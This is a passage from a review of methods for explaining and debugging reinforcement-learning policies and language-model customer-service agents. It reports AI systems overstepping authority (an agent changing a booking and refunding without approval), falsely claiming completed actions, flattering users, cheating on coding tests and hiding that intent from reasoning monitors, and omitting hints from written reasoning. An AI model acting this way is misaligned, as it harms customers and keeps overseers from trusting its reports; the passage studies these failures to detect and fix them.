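Patel, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Systems with Concept-Based Explanations*, tried Trustee on Gelato, a reinforcement-learning policy used to stream live television on Puffer. The resulting decision tree had 195 decision nodes, or 61 after pruning. The path explaining one choice of bitrate began by testing for a previous buffer level of at most 0.91, a chunk size of at most 0.05 and a past quality of at most 0.66, then continued through more tests on other inputs and other moments. An operator could understand each test but could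 not tell from any of them that the connection had become unstable.

Extracted rules are harder to understand when their inputs have no names. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compresses the Ms. Pac-Man screen into 16 learned features, then extracts decision trees from agents that play the game. One path through a tree tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 at most 6,694.608, and ends at action 7. The rule is short and exact, but a reader can't tell whether it refers to ghosts, pellets or walls. Trees extracted from most large recommenders would have the same problem.

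### Concepts in place of inputs

Patel, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Agua*, replaced the raw inputs with phrases that a network operator might use, such as "rapidly depleting buffer" or "volatile network throughput". Their tool builds its surrogate in five stages:

1. A language model reads a survey of the field and proposes concepts. An operator edits the list, and the tool removes near-duplicates. The final lists had 16 concepts for streaming and 8 for congestion control.
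2. For a sample of states, the language model turns the numbers into a written description by filling in a fixed form.
3. A text-embedding model converts the descriptions and the concepts into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. Similarity below 0.2 counts as low, 0.2 to 0.6 as medium and anything higher as high.
4. A small network, δ, learns to predict these levels from h(x), the numbers in a hidden layer of the policy when it receives state x.
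5. A linear formula learns to predict the policy's output from the concept levels.

The finished surrogate is

y = Wᵀ δ(h(x)) + b

where W holds the weight of each concept level for each action. Multiplying a weight by the predicted probability of its level gives that concept's contribution. If "rapidly depleting buffer" is high with probability 0.9 and has a weight of 2 for the lowest bitrate, it adds 1.8 to the score for that bitrate. The language model only helps with training, so its errors cannot enter an explanation directly, though they can affect what δ learned.

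In one case, Gelato chose a low bitrate although the buffer was recovering. The Trustee path for this decision had seven tests. Agua attributed the choice mostly to "extreme network degradation" and slightly to "recent network improvement". This matched the inputs, in which download times for two-second chunks had risen from one second to three, then fallen to two. When the operator asked about a medium bitrate instead, the explanation showed that throughput mattered more to the policy than the buffer did.

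Agua's fidelity on streaming was 0.983, against 0.946 for Trustee's full tree. On Aurora, the congestion-control policy, it was 0.936 against 0.215. Part of the gap is probably because Agua uses the policy's hidden layer, where the network has already done most of its computation, whereas a tree has to reconstruct the decision from raw measurements. Fidelity also counts a near miss as a complete error, which lowers the score of a tree that predicts a slightly different change in sending rate. Even so, a tree that disagrees with Aurora almost four times out of five is no use as an explanation of it.

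High fidelity does not prove that the concept names are right. When Patel and colleagues regenerated the language-model descriptions, more than 80 percent of the top five concepts stayed the same, and small amounts of noise in the inputs made little difference. These tests measure consistency, so a description that was wrong in the same way every time would pass them. The researchers warn that such errors could corrupt the training data.

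Patel and colleagues also debugged Aurora, whose sending rate rose and fell sharply even when conditions seemed stable. Agua's explanations, averaged over short intervals, linked the drops to "rapidly increasing latency". The researchers concluded that Aurora's representation of latency was distorted. They added average latency to the inputs, lengthened the history from 10 intervals to 15, lowered the learning rate and encouraged more exploration during training. The retrained policy held a steady rate close to the link's capacity.

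The result is good, but the diagnosis remains uncertain because they made four changes at once. Better training settings alone might have stopped the oscillation. The explanation may also have described an effect of Aurora's behaviour, because a sender that exceeds the link's capacity fills the queue and increases latency. Retraining once with only the latency input added, and once with only the new training settings, would have helped separate these possibilities.

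Concepts are also useful for grouping sessions. In the 2024 study, Patel and colleagues retrained Gelato on network traces dominated by "extreme network degradation". Quality rose on slow connections and stayed about the same overall. A breakdown by concept showed a slight decline that was not visible in the overall average. It occurred under "rapidly depleting buffer", when a freeze is most likely.

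### Whether the concepts are complete

An explanation built from 16 concepts cannot include any concept outside those 16. In *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions* (2026), Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst objected that such tools rely on the list covering the model's reasoning but offer no way to check that it does. High fidelity does not show that the list is complete, because a few concepts can be enough to reproduce the model's outputs even when the list leaves out much of what the model represents.

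Their test treats each concept as a direction in the model's internal numbers. It projects every recorded internal state onto the space that these directions span and calculates

completeness = variance of the projected states ÷ variance of the original states

On Agua's concept lists, this gave 13.3 percent for streaming, 8.7 percent for congestion control and 12.7 percent for detecting floods of malicious traffic. These figures are better than they look, because 16 directions would capture only 0.5 percent of the variance if it were spread evenly across the internal states' 3,096 dimensions.

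They therefore defined a second measure, which keeps only the strongest patterns of variation. It is the largest share of the total variance that the concepts still cover almost completely. Congestion control had the shortest list, with eight concepts, but was the most complete by this measure. It reached about 76 percent, which the researchers class as substantial. The other two reached roughly 58 to 64 percent, which they class as moderate.

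These scores may reflect the text embeddings that Agua learns from more than the policies themselves. Aurora, as Jay and colleagues built it, has hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, far fewer than 3,096.

Measuring variance has a more basic weakness for rare failures. As Niedermayer and colleagues acknowledge, a feature can vary little and still determine a decision. Suppose an internal feature equals 10 in one state out of 1,000 and zero in all the others. Its variance is about 0.1, compared with 1 for an ordinary feature, although it may be the one that triggers a harmful choice. Leaving it out of a concept list would barely reduce the list's measured completeness. A better check would be to alter internal features and record which ones change a decision. The researchers suggest adding gradient-based measures for a similar reason.

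### Policies that are readable from the start

A policy readable from the start, like the hotel chain's discount table, needs no separate explanation. Yi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Interpretability and Performance in Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a well-known argument for such policies. An explanation that matched a network perfectly would make the network unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must misdescribe it somewhere.

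Their recommender uses a linear formula for the Q-value at each step t:

Q_t = θ_t · x_t

Here x_t lists the features of the user, the current item and the candidate item, and θ_t holds one weight per feature. The method works backwards, fitting the last step's weights to the last reward, then each earlier step's weights to that step's reward plus the best Q-value predicted for the next step. Ordinary linear regression can give unstable weights when features overlap, so the method reduces the influence of feature combinations that barely vary in the data, and sets the strength of this correction automatically. This is a drawback for rare groups of users, because the combination that identifies them may barely vary.

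Yi and colleagues tested the formula on logged data from two Chinese companies, without a live trial. The data from Kuaishou, the video company, included 619 training sequences of six videos each, far too few to show a one-in-100,000 problem. The data from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, contained sequences of ten advertisements. A neural network scored somewhat higher on both datasets, but took about 100 times as long to train on the Taobao data. Using fewer features sometimes increased the reward. On the Kuaishou data, the reward was 0.649 with the five highest-ranked features and 0.599 with all 34. On the Taobao data, it was 0.045 with three features and 0.02 with all 14.

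A readable formula also lets an outsider check what the policy can and can't do. On the Kuaishou data, user activity had the largest share of the weight, and the researchers describe it as a significant influence on the policy. But a formula that only adds up features gives the user's activity the same effect on every candidate. If video A scores 1.0 and video B 0.8, a user's high activity might raise the scores to 1.3 and 1.1, and A would still rank first. Given the features the paper describes, the formula would rank the candidates in the same order for every user at a given step, so activity changes the predicted reward but not the recommendation. An auditor could find this limitation by working through the formula by hand, whereas finding it in a neural network might take weeks of testing.

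### Why high fidelity can miss every failure

If one state in 1,000 is harmful, a surrogate that is wrong in all of those states and right everywhere else still has a fidelity of 99.9 percent. The published surrogates disagree with their policies far more often than that:

| Policy | Surrogate | Fidelity | Disagreements per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve (streaming) | Metis tree | 84.3% | 157 |
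| Gelato (streaming) | Trustee, full tree | 94.6% | 54 |
| Gelato (streaming) | Agua | 98.3% | 17 |
| Aurora (congestion control) | Trustee, full tree | 21.5% | 785 |
| Aurora (congestion control) | Agua | 93.6% | 64 |

Even Agua's best result leaves 17 disagreements for every harmful state, so it could be wrong about every harmful state, though these figures don't show that it was. Fidelity gives all disagreements the same weight, whether harmless or disastrous. Many are probably close calls between two acceptable actions, which would explain how Metis could differ from Pensieve on 157 decisions in 1,000 and lose less than 1 percent of its quality score.

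A larger test set of ordinary states would not help much. Patel and colleagues collected 4,000 states from Gelato for training and testing combined. If one state in 1,000 were harmful, the sample would contain about four, and getting those four wrong would lower a surrogate's score no more than getting four trivial choices wrong. If a fault causes one bad decision per 100,000 sessions of 48 chunks each, it affects one decision in 4.8 million, and a sample of 4,000 has less than a 0.1 percent chance of including it.

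The remedy is to measure fidelity on the failing cases and report it separately. An engineer can take the critical steps from failed sessions found in the logs or by a failure search, give each state to both the policy and the surrogate, and compare their actions. The 95 percent bound of about 3/n for clean test runs applies here too, so if the two agree in all of 300 independent harmful states, the bound on their true disagreement rate in such states is about 1 percent. If they agree in all of only four states, the rate could still be just over 50 percent.

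An invented surrogate shows how different the two figures can be:

| Test set | Matches | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 ordinary states | 3,980 | 99.5% |
| 300 critical steps from failed sessions | 90 | 30% |
| 300 similar states from successful sessions | 294 | 98% |

This surrogate describes normal behaviour well but the failures poorly. The last row is needed because a surrogate could match every harmful choice by making the same choice in safe states too, and it would then not help explain what sets the failures apart. If the failures come from several faults, each fault needs its own row.

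When fidelity on the failures is low, the engineer can add some of the failing states to the surrogate's training data, or fit a small separate tree to those states and their near neighbours. The other failing states have to be kept out of training so that they can be used for testing. A small tree also suits formal verification, because each path through it is a separate case. However, a proof about the tree applies to the network only where the two agree.

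Once the readable version has replaced the network, as at Facebook, the engineer should replay the failed sessions under the new rule and count how many still fail, rather than measure how often the rule agrees with the network.

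## Service agents built on language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language-model service agent handles a refund, a booking change or a complaint by writing to the customer and making *tool calls*, structured commands that read or change the company's records. Its state is the whole conversation, which includes the company's rules, descriptions of the tools, and every message and tool result. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test environment for such agents. Its five fictional companies each have 27 to 38 tools and policy documents of 945 to 3,684 words. Each call to the model processes an average of roughly 12,000 to 41,000 tokens (pieces of words), depending on the model and the company. By comparison, Pensieve's state has 25 input variables.

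A language model produces one token at a time, but diagnosis is easier if the engineer treats a complete message or tool call as one action. There are still too many possible actions to list, so the engineer can't try them all, as they could with six bitrates. Perturbing an input is also harder because a sentence has no average value to substitute. The engineer has to delete or rewrite the sentence and run the conversation again.

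The reward can come from a grader (often another model that scores the reply), from the customer's approval or from the final state of the account. A grader that reads only the reply can give a high score to an agent that claims a refund it never made. Checking the account catches that error, but not a wrong description of a refund that was made correctly.

### Succeeding every time

A company may handle the same kind of refund thousands of times, so an agent that usually gets it right can still fail many customers. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced a measure of repeatability in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated retail and airline support. Their pass^k is the probability that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

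pass^k = pᵏ

If attempts are independent, an agent that is right 95 percent of the time has about a 66 percent chance (0.95⁸) of being right eight times in a row, and about a 36 percent chance of being right twenty times in a row.

A benchmark averages pass^k over its tasks, so the result depends on how failures are spread across them. An agent with a 95 percent chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of 66 percent. An agent that always succeeds on 95 percent of tasks and always fails the rest has the same average success rate, but its pass^8 is 95 percent.

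When τ-bench appeared, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of its tasks and had a pass^8 below 25 percent in retail. Li and colleagues ran newer models 20 times on each of ThinkingBox's 507 tasks:

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed every time | Passed sometimes | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
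| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but an engineer would have to debug them differently. About 70 percent of GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts were on tasks it never passed, compared with 14 percent of Kimi-K3's. A failure that happens every time is easy to reproduce, but an engineer needs many reruns to observe an intermittent one and to check a repair.

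A task that an agent never passes may be faulty. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of Princeton University's agent leaderboard, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives examples, including answer keys that require the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy, so an agent that follows the policy always fails those tasks.

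### Checking the records the agent leaves behind

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes an agent that told a traveller it had added a quiet-room request to a hotel booking. The field for special requests was still empty. ThinkingBox catches this by comparing the company's records with the expected ones after the conversation. Each attempt goes as follows:

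1. Load a fresh copy of the records, so that earlier attempts cannot affect this one.
2. Let the agent talk to a simulated customer, a second language model that has private facts such as the booking reference and gives them only when asked.
3. When the conversation ends, collect the records and compare them with the correct final state.
4. For 30 of the 507 tasks, also ask a grading model a narrow question about the reply, such as whether it says that a quiet room is subject to availability.

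If each check c returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the verdict is their product:

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

An attempt therefore fails if it leaves even one wrong field, missing record or unwanted extra change. The order of the tool calls doesn't matter, because different sequences can produce the same correct result.

Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models to see how many would have passed a weaker test. The agent ended the conversation normally in 85 percent of them. In 81 percent, it also made at least one tool call that changes records, and in 67 percent, it met both conditions and its last tool call returned no explicit error. Some of these failures would presumably look like successes in a company's logs.

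*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes an agent that exceeded its authority. A traveller asked to move a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which required a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without approval, refunded money and marked the ticket as solved, so a satisfied customer would have had no reason to complain.

For 477 of the tasks, the check does not cover what the agent tells the customer, so an agent that makes the right refund but states the wrong amount still passes. The simulated customers are also cooperative and, unlike real customers, never change their minds.

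### Training on the final state

The same verdict can serve as a reward. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. The agent made eight attempts at each, and each earned a reward of 1 or 0. In its simplest form, the method then adjusts the model according to

advantage = reward − average reward of the eight attempts

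If six of the eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.25 and each failure has an advantage of −0.75, so training makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely. If all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The researchers therefore first measured how often the untrained model succeeded and kept 187 tasks with an estimated success rate between about 8 and 90 percent.

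After 50 training steps, average success on the benchmark rose from 51.7 to 60.8 percent, and the number of tasks the agent passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. In the hotel example, Kundu and Milletari report that the trained agent left the booking alone in all 20 attempts, though 20 attempts without a violation are still compatible with a true violation rate of up to 14 percent.

PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a summary by the Korean PyTorch community, reports that the number of tasks passed at least once fell slightly, from 453 to 446. The training seems mostly to have made the agent repeat solutions it could already find. The summary also notes that the training tasks are not public, and that Microsoft's announcement and code repository give conflicting accounts of how much these tasks differ from the benchmark. According to the repository, the training tasks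 come from the same kinds of workflow as the benchmark tasks.

This form of training suits common failures much better than rare ones. The researchers would have dropped a task that the agent fails once in 100,000 attempts as too easy. Even if they had kept it and spent all of the training run's 7,200 scheduled attempts on it, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been about 7 percent. To train against such a failure, an engineer would first have to find the conditions that cause it and build tasks in which it happens often.

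The researchers found the failures by comparing records and used the same comparison to measure the improvement. They did not examine the model's internals in any of this work.

### A reward that favoured flattery

Customer approval is easier to collect than verified account states, but training on it can reward the wrong behaviour. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

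In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its best assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small extra reward for user approval can reverse a preference for an honest reply over a flattering one. In an invented example, a grader scores the honest reply 0.9 and the flattering one 0.8, while users' approval averages 0.5 for the honest reply and 1.0 for the flattering one.

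| Weight on approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The grader rates the honest reply higher in both rows, but training with the second set of weights would favour flattery. A refund agent could develop a similar fault, because customers probably rate a refund that breaks the rules higher than a correct refusal.

OpenAI's automated tests and its trial with a small share of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. OpenAI based its diagnosis on the model's behaviour and the company's record of changes to training. It did not report evidence from inside the network, or results from a version retrained without the new reward, which would have tested the explanation more directly.

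The fault was also common, and many users noticed it within days. If a reward had caused harm in only one conversation in 100,000, few users would have noticed so soon.

### What human takeover repaired on Taobao

Many companies have a person take over when an AI agent has trouble. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, from August 2024. The experiment randomly assigned 647 customer-service workers either to supervise a language-model agent on standardised requests or to handle every chat themselves. Supervisors still handled the more complicated requests. A monitoring algorithm alerted them to chats that were going wrong, and they could also use their own judgement to take over before an alert.

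On the standardised requests, chats became about 15 percent shorter and the average customer rating fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The rate at which customers came back with the same problem within seven days did not change significantly. The supervisors' other chats received slightly higher ratings, apparently because the supervisors could give those chats more attention.

The researchers then compared 11,069 chats that the agent had started with similar chats handled entirely by people:

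| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm flagged a technical problem | 44% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Algorithm flagged a frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35% | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |

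Repeat contacts are in percentage points. The durations here differ from the paper's percentages, which are the raw coefficients of a model of log duration.

Takeover repaired technical failures, though it took extra time. It did not repair chats in which the customer was already frustrated, and workers put less effort into these chats. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 in technical cases, and did less to find information and offer solutions. The frustration alerts tended to arrive late in the chat, and Wang and colleagues conclude that earlier intervention matters.

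That conclusion is weaker than the overall result, because the experiment did not assign failure types at random. The researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics, but the second row includes only customers who became frustrated, while the comparison chats also include customers who never did. Some of the 0.93-point drop probably comes from this selection. The last row shows a different problem with relying on alerts. Over a third of the chats never reached a person, and these were rated almost as far below the comparison chats as the frustrated customers' chats were.

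### Reading transcripts at scale

Companies increasingly use language models to classify chats because people can't read hundreds of thousands of them. Wang and colleagues used one to score the workers' messages for qualities such as empathy and proactivity. Two people independently labelled a sample of 500 chats, and the model's scores matched their consensus more than 85 percent of the time.

Agreement between people and language models can be much lower for unusual cases. Li and colleagues wanted to know how often ThinkingBox's simulated customers invented facts, since an invented detail can cause a failure that isn't the agent's fault. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 checked 19,390 customer messages, debated those on which they disagreed, and flagged 6.3 percent. Two people then reviewed 60 flagged and 60 unflagged messages. Both agreed with every unflagged label, but one confirmed only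 32 of the 60 flags and the other only 30.

So roughly half the flags were false alarms. The models could also have missed many inventions. All 60 of the unflagged messages checked were correct, but with a sample that small, up to about 5 percent of unflagged messages could still contain an invention. That would be up to about 900 of the 18,106 unflagged messages, not far below the 1,227 the models flagged. A reviewer searching for a rare fault should therefore read the flagged messages to confirm each one, and also read a random sample of the remaining chats.

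Simple rules can also sort failures. Li and colleagues assigned each failed attempt to the first category that applied, starting with unrecovered tool errors and failed lookups. On average, these accounted for 80 percent of failures, and "wrong state update", where a tool call worked but changed the records incorrectly, accounted for 10 percent. The order inflates the 80 percent figure, because an attempt with both a tool error and a wrong update counts only as a tool error. The researchers describe the categories as observable signs rather than causes.

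### Finding the step at fault

The engineer can also ask a language model to find the error in a failed transcript. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this task. It contains failure logs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together, with human labels for the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5 percent of the time, while the best for identifying the step was right only 14.2 percent of the time.

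When Microsoft Research presented its debugging framework AgentRx in 2026, it gave three reasons why agent failures are hard to diagnose: agents take dozens of actions, the same input can lead to different outputs, and one agent can pass an error to another, which hides the original cause.

The replay experiment by Canale and Soulis, described earlier, applied a stricter test by checking whether changing the chosen step repaired the run. Its results aren't directly comparable with Who&When's percentages, because a transcript can have several repairable steps but only one labelled error. The replay result is more useful for a service, since a correct label is little use if changing the step doesn't help the customer.

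In an environment like ThinkingBox, every change to the records goes through a logged tool call, so an engineer can easily find the call that caused the damage by comparing the records before and after each one. In the hotel example, that is the call that changed the room. The agent may have made the underlying mistake earlier, when it looked up the policy or failed to do so, and the engineer needs to use replay to find out.

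### Whether the written reasoning gives the real cause

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to explain the action without further analysis. Such an explanation is *faithful* if it describes what actually led to the action.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39 percent.

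The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing the hinted answer, which was wrong. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99 percent of questions, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time. A service agent trained with a reward that favours flattery or needless refunds may likewise develop a habit that never appears in its written reasoning.

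Reasoning can still help with detection. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. A second model caught 95 percent of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, compared with 60 percent when it saw only the actions. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed cheating, the model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. A company that wants to use written reasoning as evidence should therefore avoid training the agent to make it look good.

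These percentages describe models from early 2025, so a service would need to measure its own agent, and the hint test is easy to adapt. If the agent's reasoning for the hotel change cites the traveller's urgency, the engineer can remove the urgent wording, keep everything else the same and run the conversation 20 more times. If the agent still changes the room in about 15 of those runs, urgency was not the main cause. Ordinary behavioural testing of this kind makes the written explanation useful as evidence.

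### Probing for a false statement

The linear probes and sparse autoencoders described earlier also work on language models. A probe might detect that an agent is about to report a change it never made.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B while it followed instructions to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary chats, the probes caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive replies. They still considered this insufficient as a robust defence.

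The result is evidence from a model's internals, but the probes have the same weakness as STARLA's rules. If one conversation in 100,000 contained a deceptive reply, they would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real case. Comparing the reply with the account is also an easier and more reliable way to catch a false statement about a refund. Probes are more useful when there is no record to check against, or when an engineer wants to separate deception from error. An agent that reported success because it misread a tool result might not trigger a deception probe.

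### Forecasting rare outputs

A test of n conversations with no failures only bounds the failure rate at about 3/n. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from such a test. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so an engineer can calculate how likely a harmful output was even if the model never produced it.

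The *elicitation probability* of a query is the probability that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. For one exact output, such as a particular unauthorised refund command, it is the product of the probabilities of the command's tokens. For a broader behaviour, the engineer has to estimate it from repeated samples. The forecast depends on how the largest elicitation probability grows as the number of queries increases. If p is the largest value among n queries, the researchers' model of the extreme cases implies that

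−log p ≈ C × n^(−β)

where C and β are constants that the engineer estimates from the highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose the largest probability is one in a billion among 100 test queries and one in a million among 1,000. On a base-10 scale, −log p has fallen from 9 to 6, or by a third. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, the forecast is as follows:

| Number of queries | Largest elicitation probability |
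|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

The test would almost certainly have shown no failures, yet the forecast is that among a million queries, at least one would trigger the failure about once in every 60 attempts. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict unwanted behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry and power-seeking actions, across up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested.

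The method uses output probabilities, so it is a form of testing rather than interpretability, and it does not explain why a query is dangerous. The highest-scoring queries are still worth investigating, because an engineer can look for what they have in common before any customer is harmed.

To forecast how often a service agent will wrongly issue a refund command, an engineer has to average over many sampled conversations, because the agent reasons and calls tools before it acts, and the probability of the command depends on everything it has written up to that point. A company that uses a model through an outside provider may not have access to the token probabilities that the forecast requires. The test queries must also resemble real ones. If an airline's test contains no customer with two bookings under the same name, the forecast can't account for an agent that refunds the wrong booking.

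## Whether explanations help people find and fix faults

A faithful explanation has little practical use if it doesn't help engineers find and fix more faults. Finding and fixing a fault involves three tasks: noticing it, identifying its cause and choosing a repair. Meng and colleagues, for example, noticed and repaired the fault of Pensieve's missing bitrates without establishing what in training had caused it. An engineer can therefore succeed at one task without the others, and an explanation may help with only one. Most studies measure one or two of the tasks and give participants the answers to the rest.

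### A benchmark that scores the repair

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs in Agents*, propose to judge explanation methods by how well a broken agent works after someone has used them to repair it. The paper sets out the design of a benchmark, EvalXRL, and three hypotheses. It reports no results, so there are no effect sizes yet. Each trial would go as follows:

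1. The researchers break an agent by changing its training code or its environment.
2. A language-model coding agent, such as Claude Opus 4.8, receives the source code, the broken agent's weights and one explanation method. It can use the method repeatedly, changing the settings to test its own hypotheses.
3. The coding agent runs experiments, retrains the broken agent if it wants to, and submits a repaired version. It never has to say what was wrong.
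4. A separate program that the coding agent cannot alter runs the repaired agent and measures its performance, P.

repair score = (P_repaired − P_broken) ÷ (P_clean − P_broken), limited to between 0 and 1

P_clean is the performance of an agent without the fault. If the broken agent earns 2 points per episode, the clean one 10 and the repaired one 8, the score is 0.75. If the coding agent reaches 7 points without any explanation method, it scores 0.625, and the method gets credit only for the 0.125 difference.

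The researchers plan to plant nine faults:

| Environment | Planted fault |
|---|---|
| Treasure grid | Training clips the rewards, so large and small treasures count the same |
| Treasure grid | A penalty for each step encourages the agent to hover near small treasures |
| Treasure grid | The discount factor is 0.3 instead of 0.99 |
| Treasure grid | A large treasure earns 1.5 points instead of 10 |
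| Data-centre cooling | The agent trained on summer weather but runs in winter |
| Data-centre cooling | A temperature sensor reads 5°C too high |
| Data-centre cooling | The agent keeps switching its settings, which saves energy at each moment but breaks temperature limits |
| Traffic lights | The agent trained on off-peak traffic but runs at rush hour |
| Traffic lights | The agent keeps switching the lights, which raises throughput per second but lengthens the queues |

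The four faults in the treasure grid all lead the agent to settle for small treasures. With a discount factor of 0.3, for example, a large treasure two steps further away than a small one is worth 10 × 0.3² = 0.9 points, compared with 1 for the small one. Clipping has a similar effect because it makes the nearer treasure always look better. Someone watching the agent could notice the problem but not tell which fault caused it, and each fault needs a different repair.

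The seven candidate methods are reward decomposition, counterfactual analysis, explanations written by a language model that queries a simulator, attribution maps, extracted decision trees, policies rewritten as short programs, and video summaries of important moments. The first round will use three or four. The coding agent has no explanation method in one control and gets a plain description of the fault in the other, to show how much of the difficulty lies in making the repair. With four methods and both controls, the planned minimum of six runs per combination comes to 324 repair attempts.

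Rachum and colleagues expect different methods to help with different faults, so no single ranking of methods would be valid. They also predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one fault by drawing attention to a real symptom instead of the cause. Suppose the cooling agent's faulty sensor makes it cool too much. A reward decomposition would correctly show a large penalty for energy use. If the coding agent responded by increasing the weight on energy in the reward, the sensor would still be faulty.

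Results from language models make this prediction plausible. Rachum and colleagues cite *AuditBench* (2026), in which tools that did well when tested alone often failed to help a language-model investigator, and *ALMANACS* (2023), in which no explanation method did better than giving no explanation. Ordinary debugging information does not always help either. In another experiment they cite, giving language models complete records of a program's execution improved repairs in only two of six set-ups.

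The design may not show a benefit even where one exists. The coding agent can read the source code, and a good coding model would probably question a discount factor of 0.3. If the agent scored 0.95 on that fault without help, no method could add more than 0.05.

Average reward is also a poor measure of whether a rare failure has been repaired. Repairing a one-minute freeze in one session out of 100,000 would raise Pensieve's average session score by only 0.0026 points. That difference would be the denominator of the repair score, so ordinary variation between test runs could produce almost any result. But the design allows a separate scoring function, which for a rare fault could be the share of known failing sessions that the repaired policy handles correctly.

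### Noticing that something is wrong

EvalXRL has no results yet, so the evidence comes mainly from studies with people. Rachum and colleagues describe one in which Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) hid the pixels showing the ship's position from an agent that plays Space Invaders. After non-experts looked at counterfactual states, which are altered screens on which the agent would have chosen a different action, the share who identified the flaw rose from 57 to 90 percent.

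*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared two kinds of explanation: saliency maps, and bars showing the predicted return split into six kinds of reward. The 124 participants had never taken an AI course and were not computer science students. Each watched an agent play a simple strategy game and, at each of 14 decision points, predicted which object it would attack. After each prediction, one group saw the maps, a second saw the bars, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

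Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the control group. When the researchers pooled the groups, the advantage of seeing reward bars was significant (p = 0.012), but that of saliency maps was not, by the usual standard (p = 0.086).

The agent had a fault, though nobody had asked these participants to look for one. It predicted heavy losses from damaging friendly buildings even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned these predictions during training, when it sometimes attacked friends at random to explore, and they no longer made sense once the random moves stopped. Eight participants noticed the exaggerated predictions, and all eight had seen the reward bars. This is some evidence that reward decomposition can reveal faulty predictions to people who aren't looking for them, although about seven in eight of those who saw the bars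 did not mention the fault.

Seeing more information also had drawbacks. At three of the 14 decision points, the group with both explanations made the least accurate predictions and the control group made the most accurate ones. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Some participants tried to take everything into account when the agent was only attacking the weakest enemy.

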